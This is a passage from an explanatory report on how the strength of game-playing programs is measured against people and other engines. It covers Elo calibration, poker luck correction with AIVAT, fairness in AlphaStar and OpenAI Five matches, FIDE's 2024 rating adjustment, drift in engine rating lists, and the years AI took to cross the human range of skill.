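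Even a perfect ladder record compares a program only with the people who play on that ladder. Generals.io has several thousand active players and competitive bots, far fewer than chess, and no long-established professional scene. Ladder games also carry no prize, so people may try less hard or experiment more than they would in a match. But Mithraaaa played the same version of the program about 250 times and still lost nearly three games in four, so surprise is unlikely to explain the losses.

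Once a program passes the best human, the ladder can't show precisely how far ahead it is. Straka and colleagues estimated how the program's chance of winning falls as opponents get stronger, and extended the curve beyond the data. By this estimate, the program would win half its games against someone rated 132 on the site, where no human had passed about 109. Using only opponents rated 90 or above lowers the estimate to 123, with an interval from 108, which is about the highest human rating, to 217.

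### Opponents of known strength

A program well below the top level can get a rating by playing opponents whose ratings are already known. Suppose it plays 40 games against each of three chess engines, rated 1600, 1800 and 2000, and scores 30, 20 and 10 points. Its rating is the one at which Elo's formula predicts its actual total of 60 points. For a player rated 1800, the formula predicts scores of about 76%, 50% and 24% against the three engines, which add up to 60 points, so the program's rating is 1800.

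The individual results matter as well as the total. A program that scored 20 points against each engine would also be rated 1800, but its results would barely depend on the opponent. It would not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and its rating would poorly predict its results against other opponents. This problem can show up in tests against several opponents at different levels, but not in a match against one champion.

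Engines, which Game Arena also uses for its human calibration, are convenient because they play at any hour, don't get tired and don't learn between games. Another laboratory can repeat the same test years later if it uses the same software and hardware.

Playing more games can't correct an error in an engine's own rating. After 400 games between equal players who never draw, the margin of error from chance is only about 34 points. But if the engine's rating on the human scale is 100 points too high, the estimated rating of a program that plays it will also be about 100 points too high, even after 4,000 games.

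An engine may also be stronger or weaker against programs than its rating against people suggests. Developers often weaken an engine by limiting its search or making it sometimes choose a worse move, and the resulting mistakes can differ from those of a person with the same rating. A program that exploits these mistakes will get too high a rating. One way to check for this is to have the program play at least some games against people at the same level.

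The opponents also have to be strong enough to win sometimes. In rated games, the Generals.io program beat Human.exe, previously the strongest bot built from hand-written rules, by 13–0. With one-sided 95% confidence, this shows only that the program would win at least 79% of such games, a rating lead of at least about 230 points. Its 189–67 record against Mithraaaa is far more informative because it includes losses.

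### Poker: winnings and luck

Since poker has no common rating, researchers measure the money or chips a program wins from professionals. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that Libratus beat four leading Texas Hold'em players in 2017 and that Pluribus later extended this success to six-player tables. Libratus played two-player poker.

A program's winnings depend on who else is playing. At a six-player table, they allow only an indirect comparison with any one opponent, because the program may win most of its chips from the weakest player.

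In poker, luck makes the amount a program wins an uncertain measure of its advantage. Suppose a program's true advantage is 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds. The advantage is then 0.05 big blinds per hand, or 1/200 of the standard deviation. The program would have to play about 154,000 hands before a 95% interval around its expected result excluded zero. A chess match of that many games against a human professional would be infeasible, and playing that many hands is expensive even in poker.

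Besides replaying deals with the seats swapped, as Game Arena does, researchers can use AIVAT, a method from poker researchers at the University of Alberta, which estimates how lucky each side was and removes that luck from the result. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before analysing the match, researchers choose a way to estimate how much each situation in the game is worth to the program.
2. Each time the dealer turns a card, they compare the value of the new situation with the average over all the cards that could have come. The difference is luck.
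3. They do the same for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because they know how likely it was to choose each action.
4. They subtract all these differences from the chips actually won or lost.

For example, suppose each player has put 100 big blinds into the pot, no more betting is possible, and the program has an 80% chance of winning with one card to come. On average it will win 60 big blinds. If the last card makes it lose, it loses 100, which is 160 worse than average, so AIVAT adds 160. If the card makes it win, it wins 100, which is 40 better than average, so AIVAT subtracts 40. AIVAT records a gain of 60 in both cases, so the last card doesn't affect the score.

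Each adjustment averages to zero over the possible cards or choices, so AIVAT favours neither side, even if the estimates in the first step are poor, though poor estimates remove less of the luck. If AIVAT halves the standard deviation in the example above, the number of hands needed falls by three quarters, to about 38,000.

AIVAT can't do the same for the human players' decisions, because nobody knows how often a professional would have bluffed in the same position. It also can't correct for weak opponents.

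### Speed, sight and restricted rules in video games

In chess and Go, having a person place the program's pieces on the board hardly affects the game. But in video games, quick and accurate physical control is part of the skill. A program that receives data directly from the game and sends commands without a mouse can gain a large advantage that has little to do with strategy.

A person playing StarCraft II can see only the part of the map that the camera is showing. Canaan and colleagues recount that an early version of DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which could observe all of the visible map at once, beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, behind closed doors. DeepMind then required the program to move a camera, much as a person does, and this version lost a live match to MaNa.

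A single game isn't enough to establish that the camera caused the defeat. The live game used a changed program, and MaNa already had experience against AlphaStar. To isolate the camera's effect, DeepMind would have needed many games with and without it, against opponents who had practised equally against both versions.

Critics of the early version of AlphaStar mainly objected that it controlled many units at once with superhuman precision. Limiting its average number of actions wouldn't fully answer this, because a person wastes many clicks and a program can make a short burst of perfect ones at the decisive moment. Canaan and colleagues also report a defence of AlphaStar, that a program should use its speed if the aim is to develop methods for practical problems. That is a reasonable engineering goal, but it doesn't help anyone compare the program's strategy with a person's.

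*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a later version, which played through a camera view, had limits on how fast it could act, and competed on the publisher's ladder. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each of the game's three playable races, and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. This places the system much more clearly than a few games against two professionals do. But it would also have to outrank the remaining 0.2%, about one ranked player in 500, to be called the best.

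OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, played a restricted version of the game. Each player in Dota 2 controls one hero, and the choice of heroes is an important part of the strategy, but OpenAI allowed only a limited pool of heroes. Earlier matches also left out Roshan, a powerful monster that teams often fight over, and gave each player an invulnerable courier to deliver items. OpenAI dropped most of these restrictions before its matches against top professionals, but kept the limited hero pool.

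OpenAI Five lost to professionals in 2018 and beat OG, the world champions, in April 2019. The victory shows that it could beat the best team in a restricted version of Dota 2 that excluded some heroes. It doesn't show what would have happened with all the heroes, since the program had not learned to play the excluded ones and OG could not use its knowledge of them.

The program could also read the health and attack strength of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on units one by one. OpenAI gave it a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, which is comparable to a person's, but the program still had an advantage because it didn't have to find the target and aim a mouse. The AI researcher Mike Cook pointed to moments when it interrupted spells or coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people.

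After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. The program won 99.4% of its competitive games, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 900 rating points over its average opponent. Yet one team beat it ten times in a row, which would have been practically impossible if every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game. The average accurately summarized results against the public but was useless for predicting games against that team.

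### Can a match between people and programs be fair?

Canaan and colleagues divide the possible differences between human and machine players into seven kinds. The table gives a question and an example for each.

| Kind of fairness | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the same information in the same form? | OpenAI Five reads all visible units at once |
| Output | Can both sides act in the same ways, equally fast and precisely? | AlphaStar controls units without a mouse |
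| Experience | Have both sides practised equally? | A program can play millions of games against itself |
| Knowledge | Can both sides use the same stored information? | Deep Blue looked up openings and endgames |
| Compute | Do both sides have the same computing power? | A chess computer examines far more positions than a person |
| Psychological | Do nerves and tiredness affect both sides? | Kasparov needed rest and Deep Blue did not |
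| Common sense | Do both sides know the same things about the world outside the game? | A person guesses that coins are worth collecting |

Some of the differences favour people. In most games, they start with a large advantage in common sense, and they can read the rules, whereas many programs need extensive training even for a slight variation of a game they already play.

Generals.io, for example, equalises one of these dimensions by limiting both sides to one move every half second, so the program can't win by issuing hundreds of commands. But the program usually took only 32 milliseconds to choose a move on an ordinary laptop without a graphics processor, while a person has to look, think and click within the half second. The program also receives a perfect record of every enemy army it has seen and how long ago it saw it, which its opponent has to remember.

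The program and human players differed even more in how much they practised. Based on the training settings that Straka and colleagues report, the program played about 40 billion turns against itself, which would take around 630 years at the game's normal speed. It completed this training within a week on four graphics processors, so it learned quickly in calendar time but needed far more games than any person could play.

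Trying to remove every such difference leads to absurd results. Canaan and colleagues consider giving the human player the same tools as the program, such as its opening tables and extra boards for trying out moves. If this continues, the person eventually has the whole program, and the match is between two copies of the same algorithm. Removing tools from the program has no clear stopping point, because critics can call any method "mere calculation". Adding random errors to imitate human nerves would defeat the purpose of building a strong player.

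"Leveling the Playing Field" concludes that a contest between a human and a machine can't be completely fair unless the machine is essentially equivalent to a human. It also argues that success in any single game can't show that a program has human-level intelligence. The first conclusion seems right, but contests between people don't meet that standard of fairness either. A chess champion has usually practised more than the challenger, learned more openings or become better at handling pressure, and spectators treat all of these advantages as skill.

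Canaan and colleagues accept this point in part. They write that imperfect fairness doesn't make game results meaningless, and that researchers often remove a program's advantages after a first success, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's view of the map. What has to be equal depends on the claim. To say that the Generals.io program finished first on the ladder, researchers need only state the dates, version, interface and hardware. To say that it has a better strategy than Mithraaaa, they would need to give both sides similar views of the game and similar control over it. To say that it learns the game better than people do, they would have to count those 630 years of practice.

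## Can ratings from different years be compared?

A program's rating on a human scale always comes from comparing it with the people or engines available at the time. Such ratings can measure progress over decades only if 2500 means roughly the same strength in 2026 as it did in 1990. The Elo formula can't ensure this, because it uses only the differences between ratings. If every chess player improved by the same amount overnight, their results against one another would stay the same, and so would their ratings.

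### Why human ratings drift

When two players have the same K, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so their games don't change the total number of points in the pool. Points enter and leave the pool when players do. Suppose a junior rated 1200 joins a club of 100 players and improves over a few years to the level of the club's 1800-rated players. The junior's extra 600 points come from the other members, who lose six points each on average even though they play as well as before. This is rating deflation. The opposite is inflation, in which the same strength earns a higher rating than it used to. A newcomer who starts at 1500, loses 200 points and gives up chess contributes to inflation by leaving those points with the other players.

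A larger K for juniors counteracts deflation. If a junior with K = 40 beats an equally rated opponent with K = 10, the junior gains 20 points and the opponent loses 5, so the pool gains 15. Whether this offsets the points that improving players take from others depends on how many juniors join and how fast they improve.

A larger or better-trained population would produce more chess players rated above 2700 or 2800 even on a stable scale, though players also call such an increase inflation. Regan gives Bobby Fischer's highest rating as 2785 and Magnus Carlsen's as 2882. The two never shared a rating pool, so we can't tell from their ratings alone how much of the 97-point difference is better chess and how much is drift in the scale.

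### FIDE's adjustment of 2024

The statistician Jeff Sonas, who has advised FIDE on ratings since 2009, found that the lower part of its list no longer predicted results well. According to *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*, a news report on his work, players with a 400-point lead scored 87% in 2008–2012 but only 79% in 2021–2023, while the rating formula predicts 91%. A score of 79% corresponds to a lead of about 230 points, so the published gaps had become much too wide. FIDE blamed earlier changes to its rules. According to *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), the problem with ratings below 2000 began before the pandemic stopped most tournaments.

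On 1 March 2024, FIDE raised every standard rating below 2000 by 0.40 × (2000 − rating). It also raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400.

| Old rating | Increase | New rating |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1000 | 400 | 1400 |
| 1200 | 320 | 1520 |
| 1500 | 200 | 1700 |
| 1800 | 80 | 1880 |
| 2000 or more | 0 | unchanged |

The formula shrinks the gap between any two players rated below 2000 to 60% of its former size. For example, the gap between a 1900 player and a 1500 player falls from 400 points to 240. This lowers the stronger player's expected score from 91% to 80%, which is very close to what Sonas had observed. The change affected about 350,000 people, or as many as 85% of all rated players, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*.

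If a program had earned a rating of 1500 against club players in 2023, the same results against the same people a year later would have earned it 1700. A graph of the two tests would show 200 points of progress even though the program hadn't changed. Subtracting 800 from a rating from just after the change and dividing by 0.6 converts it back to the old scale. This conversion becomes less reliable as people play more games and newcomers arrive under different rules.

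FIDE also changed how it calculates a newcomer's first rating, and now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Someone who scored 50% in five games against players rated 1500 would previously have started at 1500. Now they would start at 1586, because the two added draws raise the average rating of their opponents.

Sonas's evidence showed that the gaps between ratings were wrong, but not which players had the wrong ratings. FIDE could instead have left players rated 1400 unchanged, shrunk the gaps between 1400 and 2000, and lowered everyone from 2000 upwards by 240 points. Every predicted result would have been the same, but Carlsen's rating would have dropped from 2837 to 2597. FIDE had good practical reasons not to do this.

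FIDE has kept changing its rules since then. In March 2024, it went back to treating any rating gap above 400 points as 400, with no limit on how often a player could benefit in one tournament. With K = 10, a 2800 player then gained 0.8 points for beating a 2100 player, instead of about 0.2 under the full gap. Twenty such wins were worth 16 points instead of fewer than four. FIDE dropped the rule for players rated 2650 or higher in October 2025, as *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports. FIDE's rules for rapid and blitz chess also exclude some games with a gap of 600 points or more, according to its *Table of changes R&B Rating Regulations* (2024).

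It is unclear whether the adjustment stopped the deflation. The blogger vladchess (2025) argues in *FIDE Ratings Revisited* that it continues, partly on the grounds that the average rating keeps falling while about 3,500 new players join each month. But newcomers are mostly weaker than established players, so they would lower the average even if nobody else's rating changed. Repeating Sonas's comparison of actual and predicted scores would be a better test, at least of the gaps between players' ratings.

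### How engine lists lost touch with people

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess programs since the 1980s by playing them against each other. These games measure only the rating differences between programs, so SSDF needed games against humans to set the overall level of its ratings. *Chess Tiger* (Laight, 1999), a post on a computer chess forum, quotes SSDF's explanation that it played several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments and shifted the whole list to fit the results.

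SSDF fitted its list to the Swedish national scale, which was hard to convert to other scales. The text that Laight quotes puts US ratings about 50 points above Swedish ones, but another copy of that text, SSDF's *Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?*, puts them about 150 points above.

SSDF also lowered the level of its ratings repeatedly. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records reductions of 49 and 23 points in 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and 70 in 1989. In August 2000, SSDF subtracted another 100 points because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's. These cuts total about 280 points, enough on their own to lower a program's rating from 2000 to about 1720.

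A few months before the last cut, Laight had asked whether Chess Tiger could deserve its SSDF rating of 2696, when only 11 people had a higher FIDE rating. Robert Hyatt, a veteran chess programmer, replied that the two lists had nothing in common except four-digit numbers. He wrote that some monkeys could easily have ratings over 2800 if monkeys played only each other.

Luck in the games against people is unlikely to explain a 100-point error. Even 300 games between equal opponents who never drew would determine the rating level to within about 39 points. A more plausible explanation is that those games mostly involved older, weaker programs, and that SSDF had rated the newer ones by their results against other programs. If programs beat each other by wider margins than they would beat people, each new generation's ratings move further from the human scale.

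Three months before SSDF cut its ratings, Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that programs of the time shared the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics and prepared openings, so a slightly better program beat its rivals more heavily than it would have beaten people. He thought the top programs were therefore rated too high and the bottom ones too low. Subtracting 100 points from every rating would then correct the top ratings but make the bottom ones less accurate.

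Opinions differ about the bottom of the lists. A player in the forum thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* thought that ratings on another list, CCRL, matched human ratings well between 2500 and 2700 but were too high for weak engines. He usually beat an engine rated 1900, often by repeating an earlier game against it move for move, and guessed that its human rating was no more than 1500. These are one person's impressions of a different list, so they don't refute Tomic, but they suggest that no single correction fits all programs.

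People and programs now play too few serious games to settle whether ratings from different years can be compared. Regan estimates that all the notable matches between them under standard tournament conditions over forty years total in the low hundreds of games. By contrast, SSDF's list was already based on 90,000 games between computers in 2003, according to ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003). SSDF complained that meaningful games against people became harder to arrange as programs improved.

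The statistical margins on these lists don't account for this problem. On SSDF's list of December 2019, which Sandin and Haworth reproduce, Stockfish 10 is rated 3529, with a margin of about 30 points. It scored 72% in 680 games against opponents with an average rating of 3366, which corresponds to a lead of 164 points. The margin accounts for luck in those games but not for errors in the opponents' ratings.

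Hardware and thinking time also affect ratings. The forum thread *elo ratings in stockfish* gives two SSDF ratings for the program Shredder 12, 3104 on an old four-core computer and 2983 on an even older single-core one. SSDF allows two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas CCRL's main list allows 15 minutes. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela Chess Zero 3444 on the CCRL list on 19 April 2026. The 208-point gap implies an expected score of about 77% for Stockfish against Leela under CCRL's conditions. But the difference between Stockfish's 3652 and an earlier version's 3529 on SSDF's list can't be attributed to the program alone, because the computer, time limit and pool of opponents also differ.

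### One program with two ratings

A chess program from Google DeepMind shows how much a rating depends on the opponents. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on 10 million Lichess games, using about 15 billion move evaluations from Stockfish 16. Their program estimates the value of each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without searching through future moves. On Lichess, its largest version earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots.

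In a single pool, a 596-point lead would mean an expected score of 97%. Here, both ratings belong to the same program.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, but bots play on. The program treats all certain wins as equally good, so it can wander between winning plans and end up drawing or even losing.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots. The two pools have few games in common, so the same number may represent different strengths in each.
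- The program occasionally makes tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do. This comes from a chess master's informal look at its games.

The team did not test which of these explanations matters most. Poor finishing alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because it would have to take away nearly half the points the program should score. The team had also reduced that problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves once all of them looked almost certain to win. A mismatch between the pools probably explains much of the difference. One check would be to have several other programs play many games against both groups and see whether they show similar gaps.

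Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament of 22,000 games between their programs and other engines. They set the level of the tournament scale by giving the largest version its rating against bots, 2299, so the tournament doesn't confirm that rating. On this scale, Stockfish 16 with 1.5 seconds per position got 2935. If they had used the largest version's rating against people instead, Stockfish would have got 3531 from the same games.

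Shifting every rating by the same amount can't reconcile all the ratings, either. Leela Chess Zero with search was rated 559 points above the largest version in the tournament but only 321 points above it on Lichess, where Leela also played bots. So the gap between two programs' ratings can differ by more than 200 points even when all the opponents are programs.

### AlphaGo Zero's 5,185

The scale on which DeepMind rated its Go programs has even fewer links to people. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, at 5,185. They rated its predecessor AlphaGo Master at 4,858 and the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739.

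AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master is well supported. It won their match 89–11, which corresponds to a difference of 363 points, close to the 327 between their ratings. Its lead over people is less well supported. Silver and colleagues connected the scale to human play by including two short matches that earlier versions played against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They explained that the ratings would otherwise be unrealistically high because the programs had played one another. Taken alone, the five games against Lee narrow the difference between him and the program he faced only to a range of more than 1,000 points, and AlphaGo Zero is rated another 1,446 points above that program.

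The error would be larger if the ratings also exaggerated the gaps between programs. If those gaps were 20% too wide, the 1,446 points would shrink to about 1,205. AlphaGo Zero was surely far stronger than the version that beat Lee, since it won 100–0 against that version, but its rating of 5,185 doesn't measure how AlphaGo Zero would score against a professional.

### Replaying, anchoring and refitting

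Programs have a great advantage over people here, because an old version can play again years later at exactly its former strength. To compare programs from different decades, a tester can:

1. run the original versions on the same computer, with the same time limit;
2. start games from a fixed set of openings, with each program playing both colours;
3. include programs of intermediate strength, so that few pairings are completely one-sided;
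4. fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once.

One experiment that Regan cites separates the effect of better software from that of faster computers. A recent engine running on a smartphone easily beat one from ten years earlier, even though the older engine had hardware fifty times faster.

A replay still can't measure how much the programs have gained against people. In the late 1980s and 1990, two groups used experiments with chess machines to predict the effect of deeper search. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, which later built Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400 for a much faster machine. Hans Berliner's team played many games between versions of a program and concluded that deeper search alone would not lead to world championship level in the foreseeable future. Regan judged that Deep Blue ended up between the two projections.

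A tester can avoid replaying everything by using a frozen anchor, a program that keeps the same code, hardware, time limit and rating. If the anchor's rating is 2500, a new program that scores 64% against it gets 2600, whether they play this year or in ten years. When new programs start to win nearly every game, the tester needs a stronger anchor and has to measure it against the old one, which adds some error each time. An anchor fixes only the programs' scale. If people improve by the equivalent of 100 points while the anchor stays the same, its rating on the human scale should fall by 100.

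Human players can't be frozen, so their ratings need a different method. Rémi Coulom's whole-history rating, which he published in 2008, estimates each player's strength at every date on which they played:

1. Each player gets a separate rating for each date.
2. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of all the results, given those ratings.
3. A second part of the model makes sudden changes unlikely. It assumes that strength wanders at random, with a variance that grows in proportion to time.
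4. The method finds the rating histories that are most probable overall, and recalculates all of them when new games come in.

For example, if strength typically varies by 60 points over one year, under the model it typically varies by about 120 over four years, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of time.

The recalculation can use later results to correct old ratings. Suppose two newcomers split a hundred games evenly, and one of them then beats several established players. Elo raises only that player's rating, while whole-history rating raises both, because their even score is evidence that they were about equally strong.

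The model can't detect an improvement that all players share, though. If they all improve at the same rate, their results against each other don't change, and the model will estimate constant ratings because it assigns a low probability to change. A frozen program that plays people in both periods would reveal the improvement. The model could hold the program's strength constant, so the program's worse results in the later period would raise the people's ratings.

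### Judging the moves

Regan and Guy Haworth tried to avoid the problem by rating players on the quality of their moves instead of their results. Regan calls this an intrinsic performance rating. A strong engine first evaluates nearly every legal move in each position. Their model then estimates how often players of a given skill choose the best move, the second best and so on. They fitted the model to thousands of games by people with known ratings so that they could convert the quality of anyone's moves into a rating.

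In their 2011 paper, *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, the probability of a move that is δ pawns worse than the best one is

p = p₀^exp((δ/s)^c)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move, and all the probabilities have to add up to 1. The parameter s measures how small a difference the player notices, and c measures how consistently they avoid large mistakes. As an invented example, take a position with three legal moves, where the second is 0.1 pawns worse than the best and the third 0.4 pawns worse. With c = 0.5, a player with s = 0.1 chooses the three moves 65%, 31% and 4% of the time. A weaker player with s = 0.2 chooses them 57%, 32% and 10% of the time. The most visible difference is that the weaker player makes the worst move more than twice as often.

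Regan and Haworth compared equally rated players from the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s, and found that the quality of their moves had stayed about the same. They concluded that there had been little or no rating inflation. Several years later, Regan still described inflation as an unproven suspicion.

Their data end in 2009, before the decline in favourites' scores that Sonas traces from 2013, so the two findings are compatible. A post in *elo ratings in stockfish* claims, without data, that a given level of play, judged by the moves, earned about 100 points less than it had twenty years earlier, which would be deflation.

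The method assumes that the engine judges moves reliably. Regan used Rybka 3, and warns that the ratings measure similarity to its play and probably stop distinguishing between players at some level below 3100. A stronger program would be rated lower for finding a good move that Rybka misjudges. Modern players also study with engines, so their moves may resemble an engine's partly because they have memorised them. Regan leaves out the first eight moves of each game, but players often prepare further ahead.

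The method also measures accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets for the opponent. In Regan's table, Berliner's program Hitech has a rating of 3085 for a 1989 match against the grandmaster Arnold Denker, but only 2445 for that year's computer championship. The difference is about three standard errors. That is less surprising for an extreme pair picked from a long table, but Denker's play may also have given Hitech easier decisions.

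Ratings estimated from short matches have large margins of error. Judged by their moves in the 1997 match, Deep Blue played at a rating of 2850, plus or minus 190, and Kasparov at 2585, plus or minus 260. These figures fit the complaint that Kasparov played below his usual level, but they don't prove it, because the upper end of his range is 2845, almost equal to his best official rating of 2851.

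### Which comparisons hold up

The most reliable comparisons over time are between frozen programs that have played each other, or the same opponents, under the same conditions, regardless of when the programs were written. Two programs in the same edition of an engine rating list come close to this, as long as the list gives their hardware. To compare editions from different years, a reader first has to check whether the list's overall rating level changed. For example, an SSDF rating from July 2000 is 100 points too high to compare directly with one from that September.

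For human players near the top of FIDE's list, ratings from up to a decade or two apart can be compared fairly safely if they differ by well over 100 points. Smaller differences could come from rating drift or a rule change. Below 2000, comparing a rating from before March 2024 with a later one requires converting one of them first.

The date when programs overtook people can be more reliable than the ratings used to find it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the date as 2006, because Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2902 on SSDF's list, above Kasparov's best FIDE rating of 2851. These ratings come from different pools of players, and the 51-point gap is smaller than the correction SSDF had made in 2000. But by September 2008 the top program on SSDF's list was rated 3238. Even if that rating was 300 points too high, the program was above Kasparov's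 best, so the 2006 date is probably off by no more than a couple of years.

The size of a modern engine's lead over people is much less certain. Stockfish 10's rating of 3529 is 647 points above Carlsen's peak of 2882, which would mean that Carlsen at that peak could expect to score about 2% against it. He might draw a few more games than that predicts, or none. Testing the prediction would take hundreds of serious games against the engine, and no leading player has played that many.

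## What do game ratings show about the pace of AI progress?

One way to measure the pace of AI progress is to count the years programs took to go from playing like human beginners to matching the best players. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published such counts for four games in October 2020.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
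| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level only) | about 21 |

The crossing took decades in all four games. The exact figures are much less certain, mainly because there are few reliable records of how well the early programs played.

### Where the dates come from

For chess, AI Impacts took the starting date from a graph in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999), which shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957 but gives no source. The machine was probably the Bernstein program, one of the first that could play a complete game. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would increase the time machines took to cross the range of human skill to 56 years.

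The end date is 2006, when Rybka's rating on SSDF's list passed Kasparov's best. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the same milestone to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which shortens the crossing to 40 years. Hardware explains part of this nine-year difference. At the end of 1997, the top program on SSDF's list was rated only 2418, but it ran on an ordinary Pentium PC, while Deep Blue had purpose-built chess chips. The most powerful chess machine could therefore win a match against the champion in 1997, but a home computer could not have done so until roughly 2006.

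Early Go programs had no ratings because they didn't play in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) instead uses informed guesses by the Go programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, which suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so programs took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human performance range.

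It ended in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 89–11. Grace points out that AlphaGo Zero would therefore have won more than half its games against Ke if the older version would have won more than 11% against him. This assumes that odds multiply, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The older version had just won a match against Ke, so 11% is a low threshold and the date seems right.

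The evidence for the draughts dates is weaker. Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television in 1956, and IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when the company showed it to shareholders. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats this as weak evidence that the program had reached beginner level. In 1962 it apparently beat Robert Nealey, who won the Connecticut championship four years later, so crossing the human range took at least 32 years if 1994 is the right end date. That year, the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Perfect play in draughts leads to a draw, so the six draws don't show which was stronger.

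*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts the time from 1998, when the original game came out, to December 2018, when AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0 in StarCraft II, a different game. The original game's built-in computer opponent could see information hidden from people. The claim that programs without this advantage could already beat a beginner in 1998 rests on private conversations with people who write such programs.

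Korzekwa's table labels these 21 years "Beginner to superhuman", but the text claims only a high professional level. AlphaStar's opponent, MaNa, had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) mostly agrees with the critics who attributed the victory to AlphaStar's superhuman control of its units. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that even a later version fell short of the very best players, so going from beginner to superhuman at StarCraft takes AI at least 21 years.

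### Chess beyond the human range

SSDF's year-end lists show that chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. The top program's rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3586 in 2023, when SSDF discontinued the list. The average gain was 50 points a year, which doubles the odds of beating a fixed opponent about every two and a half years.

The record of computer chess ratings is less tidy than it looks on a chart. For the years up to 2019, Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses figures copied by hand from a video, because the data were not available in any other format. SSDF cut its ratings by 100 points in 2000, and the year-end figures also seem to apply that cut to earlier years. Chess Tiger had a rating of 2696 before the cut, but the series gives it 2594 for 1999.

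AI Impacts treats the series as a straight line with one notable jump, in 2008. Split into shorter periods, it looks more uneven:

| Period | Top rating at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---:|
| 1984–2007 | 1631 to 2935 | 57 |
| 2007–2008 | 2935 to 3238 | 303 |
| 2008–2013 | 3238 to 3241 | less than 1 |
| 2013–2020 | 3241 to 3573 | 47 |
| 2020–2023 | 3573 to 3586 | 4 |

The rise in 2008 equaled more than five years of progress at the earlier pace of 57 points a year. Progress at the top then stopped for five years, so anyone who had extrapolated the trend from 2003 to 2008 would have badly overestimated progress over the next few years.

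The 13-point change in the last row is too small to interpret. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) gives the leader, Leela Chess Zero, a margin of error of about 30 points either way, and Stockfish 16, four points behind it, a margin of about 50. A program's rating can also move by more than 13 points when the program itself hasn't changed. Stockfish 12 led the list with 3573 at the end of 2020, but *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) implies a rating of 3549 for it.

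Stefan Pohl's test on identical notebook computers shows continuing progress. On the list he published in November 2026 (Pohl, 2026), Stockfish 16, from June 2023, is rated 3811, and Stockfish 19, from September 2026, is rated 3905. The two versions played 3,000 games against each other, with a margin of about 9 points. The gain of 94 points is about 30 a year, all of it from software, because the hardware was the same.

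The size of this gain depends on how the games start. Pohl uses openings designed to prevent draws, and they favour White so heavily that Black won only 41 of the 39,000 games on the list. Programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, so the better one can win with White and draw with Black. From balanced positions, most games between strong programs might be drawn. If 95% were draws and the newer version won all the others, it would score 52.5%, a lead of only 17 Elo points. Elo growth can therefore slow because more games are drawn, even if the programs' moves are improving as quickly as before.

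Ratings from different lists can't be joined into a longer curve of progress. The engine Reckless 0.9.0 is rated 3612 for standard chess in *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), but 3822 and 4101 on two lists for chess variants in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026). Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines this strong no longer have a realistic human rating.

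### How much was hardware?

The 303-point jump of 2008 had two possible causes. SSDF started testing programs on a much faster computer just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Katja Grace's report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which AI Impacts quotes, separates the two by comparing SSDF's list with the CCRL and CEGT lists, which also jumped at about that time although their hardware hadn't changed. The average program on SSDF's list gained 120 points, which was roughly the difference between the jump on SSDF's list and the jumps on the others. This suggests that about 120 points came from the faster computer and about 180 from the new program.

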